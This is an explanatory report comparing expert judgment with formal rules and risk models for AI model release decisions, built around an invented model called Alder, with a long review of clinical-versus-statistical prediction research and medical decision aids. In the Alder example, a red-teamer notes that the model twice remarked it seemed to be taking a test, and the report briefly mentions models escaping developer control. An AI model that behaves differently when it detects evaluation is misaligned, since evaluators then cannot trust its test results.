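# Why AI developers may trust expert judgment over formal safety risk models

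## The decision to release a model, and two ways to make it

Companies that build advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. They then have to decide whether the model is safe enough. The same question comes up earlier, when a company considers training a model further or using it internally. The main concern is rare but very large harms. For example, a model might help someone make a biological weapon, attack the computers that run a power grid, or escape its developers' control.

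An AI company can decide whether to release a model in broadly two ways. It can use a formal method, which is any fixed procedure that gives the same output for the same inputs, such as an equation, a checklist score or a numerical cut-off. Or it can rely on expert judgment, where people weigh the evidence in their heads or in discussion, without a fixed rule for combining it. Psychologists have compared the two since the 1920s, calling the first statistical prediction and the second clinical prediction. This report is about which one AI developers will trust, and whether they would be wrong to prefer judgment.

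### An invented case

Suppose a company wants to release a finished model called Alder next month. (The example and its figures are made up.) The company has run three kinds of test on whether Alder could help someone make biological weapons. On a benchmark, a standard set of questions with known answers, Alder solves 61% of laboratory troubleshooting problems, while practising virologists average 50%. A red team, a group the company asked to try to misuse the system, has spent two weeks with it. Two of the team's six biologists think Alder would help a beginner substantially, and four do not. Finally, 120 people without laboratory training tried a harmless stand-in for the real work. Nine of the 60 using Alder finished, compared with six of the 60 using only the internet.

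The company also has a policy with a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. The company may not release a model that gives "significant help" to people with basic training until extra safeguards are in place, and building them would take two months.

The developer could instead let a rule decide. Before testing began, the safety staff turned "significant help" into a score. A model gets one point if it beats the virologists on the benchmark, one if novices who use it finish at least 1.5 times as often as the others, and one if at least half the red team calls the help substantial. If a model gets two points, the developer delays its release. Alder gets the benchmark point. It also gets the trial point, because nine novices finished with its help and six without, a ratio of exactly 1.5. It misses the red-team point, but two points are enough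 to delay its release. Anyone who did the sum would get the same answer. If one fewer novice had finished with Alder's help, the ratio would have been 1.33 and the developer would have released Alder on schedule.

The alternative is to let a committee decide. Five people read the same file and talk for three hours. The biologist points out that answering questions is very different from growing cells, and that a gap of three people could easily be luck. The biologist is right about the gap, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.6 to 4, so the trial is consistent both with a model that hinders people and with one that quadruples their success. The head of safety brings up a red-teamer's note that Alder's output twice included the remark that it seemed to be taking a test. The scoring rule doesn't cover such remarks. The committee gives the note some weight but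 doesn't record how much. The head of product mentions that a competitor will release something similar within weeks. The committee votes four to one to release Alder and monitor its users closely.

A company can use both methods as long as they agree, but when they disagree it has to choose one. The psychologists Grove and Meehl (1996) made this point in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, in response to the common suggestion to use both. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school, and the dean's committee looks at the same facts and predicts that the applicant will do poorly, the school cannot both admit and reject the applicant. In the same way, a company cannot both release Alder and delay its release.

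### Gathering evidence and combining it

The two methods differ in how they combine evidence, and both can use expert opinions and numbers. The red team's ratings are expert opinions, and they went straight into the score, while the committee spent much of its three hours on percentages. Grove and Meehl separate the kind of data from the way of combining them, and any kind can go with either way. One of their examples is a scale that Wittman published in 1941 to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. One of its 30 items was a psychiatrist's view of whether the patient's character was more "anal" than "oral". That judgment was very impressionistic, but once the psychiatrist had written it down, a clerk could add it up with the rest.

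So experts may supply every input to a rule, and the dispute is over who or what combines those inputs. Experts usually write the rule as well. Somebody at Alder's developer chose 1.5 and decided that each test should count for one point, and both choices were judgments rather than experimental results. Using a rule changes the timing of such judgments, because the people who write it make them before they know which answer they will favour.

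Two experiments from February 2026 suggest how much a release decision can depend on how the evidence is combined. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with access to language models and 6.6% of those with only the internet, which is not a significant difference. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on biology problems at a computer rather than in a laboratory. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without.

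The two results measure different things and do not contradict each other, but a release decision has to combine them. A committee might reason that amateurs fail at the hands-on work, and so give more weight to the laboratory trial. It might also reason that the models in that trial date from mid-2025 and that newer ones could do better. A rule would need to fix the weights beforehand, and even "go by the laboratory trial" is too vague to be a rule. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the fact, they estimated that the models raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the same trial, a rule that blocks release if the main outcome differs significantly would allow the model, while a rule that blocks release if the best estimate is above 1.3 would stop it.

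### From a test result to a risk

Benchmarks, red-team exercises and novice trials are capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. They don't measure the chance that somebody gets hurt. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes capabilities as only the source of risk. Novice trials come closest to real life, but participants are given a goal, a laboratory and materials, which a would-be attacker must find alone. This caveat comes from *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. According to the report, estimating risk from a trial also requires the number of people who might attempt an attack, their likelihood of going through with it and their odds of success outside the test, and there is no agreed way to do this.

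The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that a red team's failure to find danger does not show that the danger is low, because testers often miss flaws, particularly when they have limited access or resources.

A threshold specifies what a company must do given a certain result, such as a model having a particular capability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds like Alder's from risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. A well-known risk threshold in American aviation is that failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. AI companies typically have no explicit numerical limit of this kind, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing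 Frontier AI Frameworks* describes how they tend to apply two thresholds, first whether the model has a dangerous capability, then whether the safeguards make it acceptable to go ahead anyway. Companies often phrase the second threshold with words such as "sufficiently" and "appropriately", so someone has to judge when those words apply.

To compare Alder with a risk threshold, the company would need a risk model, an explicit account of how harm could come about, with a probability or frequency for each step and a size for the harm. Murray and colleagues calculate risk as a product of three terms:

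risk = how often someone starts × chance that the whole chain of events succeeds × harm if it does

In a made-up example, twenty people a year make a serious attempt, each has one chance in 10,000 of succeeding, and a success kills 10,000 people on average. That comes to 20 expected deaths a year without Alder. If all twenty use Alder, and it multiplies their chances by the 1.5 from the trial, the figure rises to 30, or ten extra deaths a year. If safeguards keep nine attempts in ten from getting any help, Alder adds only one expected death a year. A company with a limit of two extra deaths a year could then release Alder with the safeguards but not without them.

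The answer is also very uncertain. If 1.5 is replaced with the two ends of the trial's confidence interval, Alder's estimated effect without safeguards ranges from about eight fewer deaths to about 60 more. The trial also informs only one of the terms, and the figure of twenty attempts isn't based on a count.

Where data are missing, the numbers come from experts, usually through expert elicitation, a structured way to get numerical estimates from several people and combine them. *Eliciting and Analyzing Expert Judgment* (Meyer and Booker, 1990) is a guide to the practice written for the US nuclear regulator. Nuclear engineers needed elicitation for probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of an accident by breaking it down into component failures. Murray and colleagues ask each expert for a best guess and a range, then run a simulation that draws many combinations of values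 from those ranges. This produces a spread of possible risks instead of a single figure. Their earlier paper, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), tried this for one step in a risk model. Workshop participants estimated how scores on a cybersecurity benchmark translate into probabilities in a model of a cyberattack. The paper presents the result as a preliminary demonstration.

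A safety case, by contrast, is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Alder's might claim that the model, with its safeguards, does not materially raise the chance of a biological attack. It would divide that claim into smaller ones about beginners, safeguards and monitoring, and support each with test results. A risk model's output could be part of the evidence. But someone still has to judge whether the argument is convincing, so a safety case is better seen as a way to discipline expert judgment than as a replacement for it.

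The discipline of writing a formal safety case can fail. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and takes from that tradition the term "paper safety" for a case that merely rubber-stamps a conclusion. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) warns that, with AI drafting the documents and pressure to release quickly, writing a good safety case may no longer be decent evidence that the people involved understand their system.

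### What "not adopted" can mean

Suppose it turns out that AI developers have not adopted formal methods. That could describe four quite different companies.

One company has a scoring rule but never uses it. A second puts Alder's two points in the committee's file as advice, alongside everything else. A formal method that professionals are free to ignore is called a decision aid. A third company normally follows the score but occasionally departs from it, which is called an override. The last company always follows its rule but uses judgment to set the inputs.

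That last arrangement is the easiest to miss. Someone had to decide whether the ninth novice in the Alder trial had really finished the task. If a stricter assessor had said no, the ratio would have dropped to 1.33, and the company would have released Alder with records showing that it had followed its rule exactly.

These differences affect both what one recommends and how one explains a company's decision to ignore a formal rule. Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to "inform" decisions and not to "determine" them, at least until risk estimates become more reliable. They are in effect asking for a decision aid, so a company that took their advice would have adopted a formal model under one definition but not under another. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for choosing a human forecaster over a formal method that predicts better, especially after seeing the method err.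 A company can therefore ignore a rule that has never predicted anything well without showing algorithm aversion.

### Two worries

One worry about relying on judgment is that the people who decide whether to release Alder have spent a year building it and want it to be safe, and their company earns money if they release it. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable once they have seen the estimate, and that setting a limit in advance makes this harder. Outsiders can't easily correct such a decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that there is no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

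The worry about numbers is that they may reassure people who should not feel reassured. "One extra death a year" sounds like a measurement. If it is still too high, the head of product can suggest that twenty attempts a year is too pessimistic, and assuming two attempts instead cuts the figure to a tenth. Koessler and colleagues also warn that a company can exploit the subjectivity of the estimates to get the result it wants, "with an added veneer of plausibility". Commercial interest can therefore influence a formula as well as a meeting. The formula has the advantage that critics can see and challenge the assumed number of attempts, provided the company publishes it.

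Murray and colleagues add that numerical predictions are easier to prove wrong. This is a real advantage for predicting cybercrime losses, which people can tally every year, but much less of one for predicting catastrophes. In the made-up risk model, if there are no safeguards, an attack succeeds about once in 500 years without Alder and once in 333 years with it. No one can observe attacks for long enough to learn which figure is nearer the truth. With so few events, it is nearly impossible to check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. The committee's confidence is no easier to check, because both a careful committee and a reckless one will feel vindicated if Alder is released and nothing happens.

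Formal methods earned their reputation in fields where predictions can be checked sooner. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) found them about 10% more accurate than expert judgment on average in studies of human health and behaviour. Researchers in these fields could wait a few months or years and count who had recovered or broken parole.

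## Statistical rules against expert prediction, 1954 to 2025

The psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* set the terms for these comparisons. Meehl had some sympathy with both sides. He came to psychology as a high-school student through the ideas of Freud and his followers, then studied in Minnesota under strict behaviourists who insisted on measurement (Recht, 2025, *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*).

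In the 1940s many psychologists doubted that statistics were much use for predicting what a particular person would do. Gordon Allport argued that we can't infer any one delinquent's chances of reoffending from a rate of 80% among delinquents from broken homes. He thought each was certain either to reoffend or not, and that someone who knew all the causes at work in that delinquent's life could predict which. In 1952 the epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered critics of this kind by arguing that if every patient were truly unique, doctors could not learn from their earlier patients either. Meehl agreed with Allport that people are unique, but thought researchers could still count how often experts were right.

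Meehl also narrowed the question to predictions that have a few possible answers and can later be checked, such as those behind a parole board's decision to release a prisoner or a law school's decision to admit an applicant. He thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions.

*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes Meehl's two main rules for a fair comparison between experts and formulas. The expert and the formula should work from the same data. Researchers should also guard against a formula that only fits the quirks of old cases, for instance by testing it on new ones. Researchers have often broken the first rule, usually by giving the expert extra information, such as an interview. Grove and Meehl found no study that gave the formula more information than the expert. Extra information could therefore explain an expert's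 win in these studies, but not a formula's.

### The early studies

The oldest comparison Meehl found dates from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons. Burgess listed 21 facts about each man, such as his age, his offence and whether he had ever held a job, and gave him one point for each favourable fact. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points.

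Prison psychiatrists had judged the same kind of cases. In Recht's account, one psychiatrist was right about 85% of the men he expected to succeed and 30% of those he expected to fail. A second psychiatrist's figures were 80% and 51%. Burgess's tally, with a cutoff of ten points, got 86% and 51%. Grove and Meehl read the study slightly differently and give the psychiatrists a small edge in predicting success, but find them much worse at predicting failure. The psychiatrists also had an advantage that doesn't show in these percentages, because they could mark a man as uncertain, and often did, while the tally gave a prediction for everybody.

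In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of students' grades with those of an equation that used only an aptitude test score and high-school record. The counsellors had both of these, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview, but their predictions were no more accurate. For women the two methods did about equally well. For men the equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.45 with their actual grades, against 0.35 for the counsellors' predictions. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

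The most lopsided early result came from Wittman's scale for predicting how patients would respond to electroshock therapy. The scale correctly predicted the outcome for 90% of the patients who went into remission, while the psychiatric staff did so for 52%. Among patients who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%. Over all 343 patients, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the staff about 45%. These figures probably overstate the staff's accuracy, because a staff meeting also judged how each treatment had turned out.

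By 1954 Meehl had found about 20 studies comparing clinicians' predictions with a formula's. He originally counted one in which the clinicians predicted better, but that study contained a statistical error and should have counted as a tie. The formula did at least as well in all the others.

### Three meta-analyses

Meehl's book annoyed many clinicians, and many researchers ran their own comparisons, some hoping to prove him wrong. Grove and colleagues gathered 136 studies containing 617 comparisons, on subjects ranging from medical diagnosis to business failures and football games. They counted a study as a tie unless the gap in accuracy was at least about as large as the one between 50% and 60% correct. Formulas did better in 64 studies, experts did better in 8, and the other 64 were ties.

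The tally of 64 wins and 8 losses is the version of the result most favourable to formulas. Depending on how Grove and colleagues ran the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and experts in 6% to 16%. Ties were common in every analysis, and Grove and Meehl argue that they should count for the formula because it is cheaper. Meehl once estimated that deciding by case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

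The eight studies in which experts did better than formulas had nothing obvious in common. Grove and Meehl, who had hoped to find a field in which experts reliably did better, attributed those results to chance and to the experts' extra information. Experience and professional training made little difference to how well experts did compared with formulas.

Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues (2006) studied part of the same question in counselling psychology. Their strictest sample contained 48 comparisons, in which statistical methods were on average 13% more accurate than clinicians. According to Recht, 52% of the comparisons favoured the statistical method, 38% were about even and 10% favoured the clinician.

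Hiring and university admissions are closer to the daily work of a company's managers. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies and measured how strongly experts' and formulas' predictions correlated with later performance. A formula fitted to one group of applicants will do somewhat worse on the next, because it has partly fitted chance patterns in the first group, so they corrected for this in two ways. The milder correction estimates how well the formula would predict if its weights were exactly right for the whole population, and the stricter one estimates how well it would predict in a new sample.

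| Outcome | Samples | Experts | Formula, milder correction | Formula, stricter correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Results in job training | 2 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Academic grades | 6 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Kuncel and colleagues emphasise that formulas predicted job performance more than 50% better than experts did. With the stricter correction, the advantage is about 43%, and on two of the five outcomes it disappears. Still, experts did not predict any outcome better than formulas did. Before any correction, experts did better in only one of the 25 samples, in which faculty ratings of 38 graduate students beat a formula by 0.74 to 0.54.

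A formula can predict better than experts and still predict poorly. Dawes and colleagues describe a study of parole in Pennsylvania in the late 1970s, where the board followed its interviewer's recommendation in all but one of 743 cases. About a quarter of the people it released failed within a year. None of the interviewers' ratings had a correlation above 0.06 with any of these failures, which made them close to worthless. A formula using the type of offence, the number of convictions and the number of prison rules broken reached 0.22, but anyone who relied on it would still often have been wrong.

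### Why the rules win

Experts are often much better at noticing relevant evidence than at combining it. In 1972 Hillel Einhorn asked pathologists to examine biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then usually fatal. The pathologists rated each slide on nine features and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall rating had almost no relationship to how long patients lived. A formula that combined the nine ratings did predict survival, though modestly, so the pathologists had seen useful information in the slides that their overall rating failed to capture.

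One reason is that people are inconsistent. They give a fact more weight on one day than on another, or for one applicant than for the next. Lewis Goldberg showed in 1970 that this makes judgments less accurate. He studied 29 clinicians who had used a personality questionnaire to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments, without using the patients' actual diagnoses, and then checked the formulas against those diagnoses. Every formula was more accurate than the clinician it imitated, because it applied the clinician's general approach, including any mistakes in it, consistently. The improvement is small, but by 1981 researchers had found it in 15 studies of various tasks.

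Experts also have trouble choosing weights, but the exact weights usually matter little. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan reported in 1974 that formulas with randomly chosen weights did as well as formulas modelled on the judges, as long as each cue counted in the right direction. Equal weights also work well. Suppose one formula counts the first of two cues twice as heavily as the second, and another counts them equally. If the cues have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the two formulas' predictions will have a correlation of 0.98. If the cues are unrelated, the figure is still 0.95. The cues in these studies usually overlap; for example, students with good test scores also tend to have good grades. This is why Burgess's method of giving each fact one point worked.

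The hard part of designing such a formula is choosing which factors to include and whether each should raise or lower the score, which takes expertise. After that, spending weeks debating whether a factor's weight should be 1.2 or 1.5 is probably a waste of time.

Outcomes are also noisy. Whether someone succeeds on parole depends partly on which old friends they happen to meet in their first few days out of prison, which nobody can know in advance. A formula fitted to past cases allows for such accidents automatically, because they have already made its predictions less extreme. An expert is tempted to tell a story about the case instead. Interviews seem to make this worse. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did worse relative to formulas when the evidence included an interview. Kuncel and colleagues suggest that assessors may pay too much attention to a candidate's manner, which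 could have little to do with the job.

Dawes and colleagues add that hindsight makes people overconfident. After a parolee reoffends, people can easily find a cause in the file, but few check for the same cause in the files of parolees who did not reoffend.

### The lens model

Psychologists use the lens model, which Egon Brunswik developed in the 1950s, to separate these sources of error. The judge cannot see the outcome directly and has to look at it through a set of cues, as if through a lens. In simplified form:

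accuracy = knowledge × predictability × consistency

All four measures are correlations. Accuracy is the correlation between the judge's predictions and the actual outcomes. Knowledge is how closely the judge's usual weighting of the cues agrees with the best possible weighting. Predictability is how well the best weighting predicts the outcome. Consistency is how closely the judge sticks to their usual weighting.

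Suppose a parole officer has knowledge of 0.9 and consistency of 0.7, in a job where predictability is 0.6. The officer's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.378. A formula that applies the officer's usual weighting the same way every time has a consistency of 1, so its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The best formula would score 0.6. Inconsistency therefore accounts for nearly three quarters of the gap between the officer and the best formula, and someone who knew nothing about parole except what this officer usually does could achieve most of the improvement.

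The simplified equation leaves out a residual term, which represents anything the judge knows that a weighted sum of the cues misses. The officer might notice, for example, that a steady job matters only for people with families. The full equation adds:

C × √(1 − predictability²) × √(1 − consistency²)

C is the correlation between the part of the officer's predictions that the usual weighting does not explain and the part of the outcome that the best weighting does not explain. If the officer departs from the usual weighting for good reasons, C is positive. In this example the term is about 0.57 × C. The officer would do as well as the formula that copies him or her if C were about 0.28, and as well as the best formula if C were about 0.39.

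Real values seem to be much lower. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2008) combined lens-model statistics from 249 tasks in 86 papers and found that people's judgments were fairly accurate on average. Kuncel and colleagues, summarising this work, say that C was typically zero or very small. A formula could therefore have captured most of what the experts knew.

Inconsistency may not be the problem in every case. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* criticizes earlier reviews for not correcting properly for measurement error. A conference abstract that applied such corrections to ten medical tasks, *Detect and Correct the Lies That Data in Medical Studies Tell*, estimated physicians' consistency at 0.96. If that is right, a perfectly consistent copy of a physician would be only about 4% more accurate than the physician,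 compared with 43% for the copy of the parole officer. These corrections may also remove some real inconsistency, because when a doctor rates the same patient differently on two days, the difference can look like measurement error.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known argument for overruling a formula. In his example, a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but then someone learns that the professor is in a hip cast with a broken leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are rare, so it would be silly to stick with 84%.

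Each such fact is rare, but there are many of them, so together they might affect a lot of cases. Clinicians have used the example to defend their freedom to depart from formulas in general. Grove and Meehl reply with arithmetic. Suppose an expert and a formula make yes-or-no predictions in 100 cases and agree on 80 of them. They do equally well on those 80. If the expert is right in 12 of the other 20, the formula is right in only eight, and the expert is more accurate overall. But experts are rarely more accurate overall, so when they depart from the formula, they must usually be wrong.

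Grove and Meehl themselves point out a gap in the argument. Some of the 20 disagreements may be real broken legs and the rest ordinary inconsistency. Suppose four are broken legs, and the expert is right about all four but only five of the other 16. The expert is then right in nine cases and the formula in 11. Had the expert overruled the formula only for the four broken legs, the expert would have beaten it by four cases. Telling experts never to depart from a formula could therefore prevent the few departures that help.

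Grove and Meehl conclude that experts should set a high bar for overruling a formula. In 1996 they knew of no study that had measured how often real broken legs turn up, though field data about overrides now bear on that question. They also explain that the original example is convincing because anyone can see the cast and everyone knows that a cast limits a person's mobility. A parole board that feels a prisoner has "really changed" has no such visible evidence and no such well-known effect to rely on.

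Dawes found that a simple cut-off could remove 55% of the applicants whom the psychology admissions committee at Oregon went on to reject, without removing anyone it accepted. The next year he tested whether the cut-off would miss exceptional applicants. He told his colleagues that they would see only applicants above it, but he slipped in every applicant below it who seemed to have some special strength that grades and test scores missed. Nobody noticed, and none of these applicants was rated highly enough to have a chance of admission. For each of them, someone above the cut-off had a comparable strength. This is good evidence that the cut-off reproduced the committee's decisions, but the test didn't measure whether the committee was right to reject those applicants.

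### What clinicians objected to

Grove and Meehl answer 17 objections to formulas. They call two of the objections immoral and concede that a few raise interesting questions.

Like Allport, many clinicians objected that statistics concern groups, whereas a patient is an individual. Grove and Meehl respond by asking the reader to imagine a prisoner forced to play Russian roulette once, with either a revolver that has one of its six chambers loaded or a revolver that has five loaded. Nobody would be indifferent between the two, even though a single play involves no group and no average.

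Others said that the results didn't apply to them, since some clinicians are better than others. Grove and Meehl suppose that 20 studies have tested 100 clinicians and that one or two beat the formula. Clinicians who have never tracked their own accuracy have little reason to assume they are in the top 1%. Goldberg gave judges immediate feedback over 861 trials, and they still did much worse than a formula that added up four scores with equal weights. Feedback can also improve a formula, which will then apply the correction in every case.

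Some evidence that clinicians care about, such as a nurse's note that a patient seems withdrawn, is hard to put into numbers. A formula can use such impressions, as Wittman's scale did, though Grove and Meehl admit that coding them loses nuance. But clinicians in these studies usually had the nuance, and it did not help them enough to predict better than the formulas.

A formula from another hospital may not suit local patients, and any formula may go out of date. Defenders of formulas usually reply that a clinician's experience also comes from particular places and times. Kuncel and colleagues add that changing circumstances do little damage unless a cue that once predicted good outcomes starts to predict bad ones, which they say nobody has observed in hiring. This seems too optimistic for other fields. Recht points out that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems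 because they become less accurate, while medical risk scores can remain unchanged for decades after they have stopped working well. An old formula can be worse than a current expert, so someone has to keep checking that it still works.

Critics have also attacked individual studies. For example, psychiatric staff who expect a patient to become violent may take precautions that prevent the violence, and their correct prediction then looks like a mistake. Dawes and colleagues accept that critics can find an alternative explanation for almost any single study. They object that critics need a new explanation each time, usually without data to support it, while a single explanation covers all the studies.

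Formulas can also seem cold. Grove and Meehl compare using them to prescribing penicillin. A doctor who prescribes it because it works best on average can still be kind to the patient. The Oregon psychologists later told applicants their screening formula and the chance of admission at each score, and few admissions committees have been as open about how they judge applicants. The psychologists did this so that people with no chance could avoid the work and the $25 fee.

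The most important objection for AI developers is that many problems have no tested formula. Grove and Meehl agree that nobody can use a formula they don't have. They suggest making one by pooling the opinions of local experts, and predict that it would almost certainly do at least as well as those experts do now. Goldberg's results make that plausible where experts already predict fairly well, but if nobody knows which cues point to a good outcome, a formula made from expert opinion will be consistently wrong.

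### When the result holds

*Clinical versus statistical prediction*, a 2005 review of Meehl's work, concluded that his verdict had stood up extremely well. Recht agrees but thinks the verdict is less surprising than it looks. He argues that statistical rules beat intuition "almost by definition" when the question has a small number of possible outcomes, the data are machine-readable, and people judge success by the average over many cases.

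The reasoning starts with people whose files are identical. Say that a share q of them will reoffend, and that a forecaster assigns each of them the same probability p. A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the person reoffends, 0 if not). Lower is better. The average score for the group is:

q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p²

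This is lowest when p equals q, so the best forecast for everyone in the group is the group's reoffending rate. Other scoring methods can give a different best forecast, but it still depends only on that rate and the scoring method. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of scoring method determines which way of predicting is best.

Suppose that 30 of 100 prisoners with identical files will reoffend. A rule that gives each prisoner a 30% chance of reoffending scores 0.21. An expert acting on hunches gives half of them a 10% chance and the other half a 50% chance. If the hunches are unrelated to who reoffends, the expert scores 0.25, which is worse than the rule. If the hunches are exactly right, so that five people in the first half reoffend and 25 in the second, the expert scores 0.17, which is better than the rule.

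But in that case the expert has noticed something missing from the files. Meehl answered that once the expert can put it into words, researchers can check how often it is right and add it to the formula if it helps. They can even record a bare feeling of being surer than usual. This is why he ended his book by predicting that "always the actuary will have the final word."

Recht's argument proves less than "almost by definition" suggests. It shows that the best possible forecast is statistical, but no one knows the true rates in advance, so a formula has to estimate them from past cases. That requires enough cases and a future that resembles them. If the file contains too many items, hardly any two people will be identical, and if it contains too few, the formula will miss things that matter. Recht acknowledges these limits and warns that it is quite possible to do statistical prediction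 badly. Researchers had to count results to learn that Burgess's crude tally could keep up with psychiatrists, because the argument alone didn't establish it.

The condition about averages also limits what comparing rules with experts can settle. A family doctor or trial judge may care about things the score leaves out, and the person in front of them cares about their own case. Recht worries that too many rules will erode expertise and take discretion from people who use it well. Averages also require a supply of finished cases, such as Burgess's 3,000 parolees, so people dispute whether these conditions can hold for AI catastrophes.

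## Decision aids that doctors left unused, 1972 to 2026

Emergency departments see the same few problems thousands of times a year and usually learn within days what was wrong with each patient, which makes these problems well suited to statistical prediction. By the early 1970s, researchers had a program that diagnosed one common emergency better than senior doctors did, but getting doctors to use such aids proved much harder than building them.

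### A program for abdominal pain

In 1971 the surgeon F. T. de Dombal and his colleagues tested a diagnostic program on 304 patients who came to the General Infirmary in Leeds with sudden abdominal pain. The program chose among seven diagnoses, including appendicitis, a perforated ulcer and "non-specific" pain, for which surgeons find no serious cause.

The program used Bayes's theorem, a rule for updating probabilities as evidence comes in. Of the patients in Leeds, 85 turned out to have appendicitis and 149 non-specific pain. If those were the only two possibilities, the odds of appendicitis would start at 85 to 149, or about 0.57. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 70% of people with appendicitis and 20% of the others have a certain kind of tenderness. Finding it multiplies the odds by 70/20, to about 2, which is a probability of 67%. If a second finding is twice as common in appendicitis,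 the odds rise to about 4 and the probability to 80%. The program did this for every item on the patient's form and every disease on its list.

The program correctly diagnosed 279 of the 304 patients, or 91.8%. The most senior clinician to see each patient correctly diagnosed 242, or 79.6%. The program used what a mid-ranking doctor had recorded at the first examination, while the senior clinician often came hours later, when the signs were clearer. The program identified 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis and misdiagnosed six cases of non-specific pain as appendicitis. The senior clinicians identified 75 and misdiagnosed non-specific pain as appendicitis 27 times. The researchers counted as errors ten cases that the program could not have diagnosed correctly, eight because the disease was not on its list and two because the doctors could not agree on what to enter.

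De Dombal's team compared the program to a stethoscope, which doctors find helpful but may disregard. The trial had covered 552 patients when it closed in August 1972, with much the same result. The surgeons had also improved a good deal. The share of appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%, but after the trial the figures drifted back towards their old levels.

A much larger trial later tested the program in eight British centres, with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reported that the first doctor to see the patient made the right diagnosis in 45.6% of cases before the program was introduced and 65.3% afterwards. The rate of burst appendices fell by about half. The death rate fell from 1.20% to 0.92%, though that could be chance.

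The computer accounted for only part of the improvement. At four of the centres, some doctors received only a structured form that listed what to ask and examine, and their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7%. Doctors who had both the form and the computer reached 64.8%, so more than half of the improvement came with the form alone. The program was right in 68.2% of the cases that doctors ran through it, far below its accuracy in Leeds. One likely reason is that more junior doctors were now examining the patients, and the program relied on their findings.

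Doctors in the trial ran the program themselves in only 44.5% of the cases where they were supposed to get the computer's opinion. A research assistant ran it for them in another 29.6%. The combined figure of about three quarters is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that doctors will use a good aid.

### A calculator for chest pain

In the early 1980s American hospitals admitted 1.5 million people a year to coronary care units because doctors suspected acute cardiac ischaemia, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle. About half of them did not have it. Pozen and colleagues used data on 2,801 patients to build a formula that calculates the probability of ischaemia from seven facts, four from the patient's history and three from the electrocardiogram. The calculation took 20 seconds on a pocket calculator. In a 1984 trial with 2,320 patients at six New England hospitals, unnecessary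 admissions fell by 30%, and the team estimated that general use would prevent 250,000 such admissions a year.

In that trial too, a research assistant did the calculation and handed the doctor the answer. Corey and Merenstein (1987), in *Applying the Acute Ischemic Heart Disease Predictive Instrument*, tested the formula without an assistant at a 250-bed community hospital in Pittsburgh. They put it on a worksheet that took doctors 30 to 60 seconds to complete. During a randomised trial, staff enrolled 58 of 462 eligible patients, or 12.6%. The researchers then dropped the consent forms, which they thought had been a nuisance, left the worksheets in a dispenser and began visiting only once a week. Doctors used the aid for two of the next 71 eligible patients, even though it had become easier to use.

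Corey and Merenstein interviewed the six doctors who had used the worksheet most. None said it gave them new information, and none wanted to keep it. Only one thought it took too much time. Several complained that the formula could give the same probability to a patient whose electrocardiogram showed a heart attack in progress and to one with an old, harmless-looking abnormality called right bundle branch block. After seeing such an obvious error, doctors stopped trusting the number in later cases.

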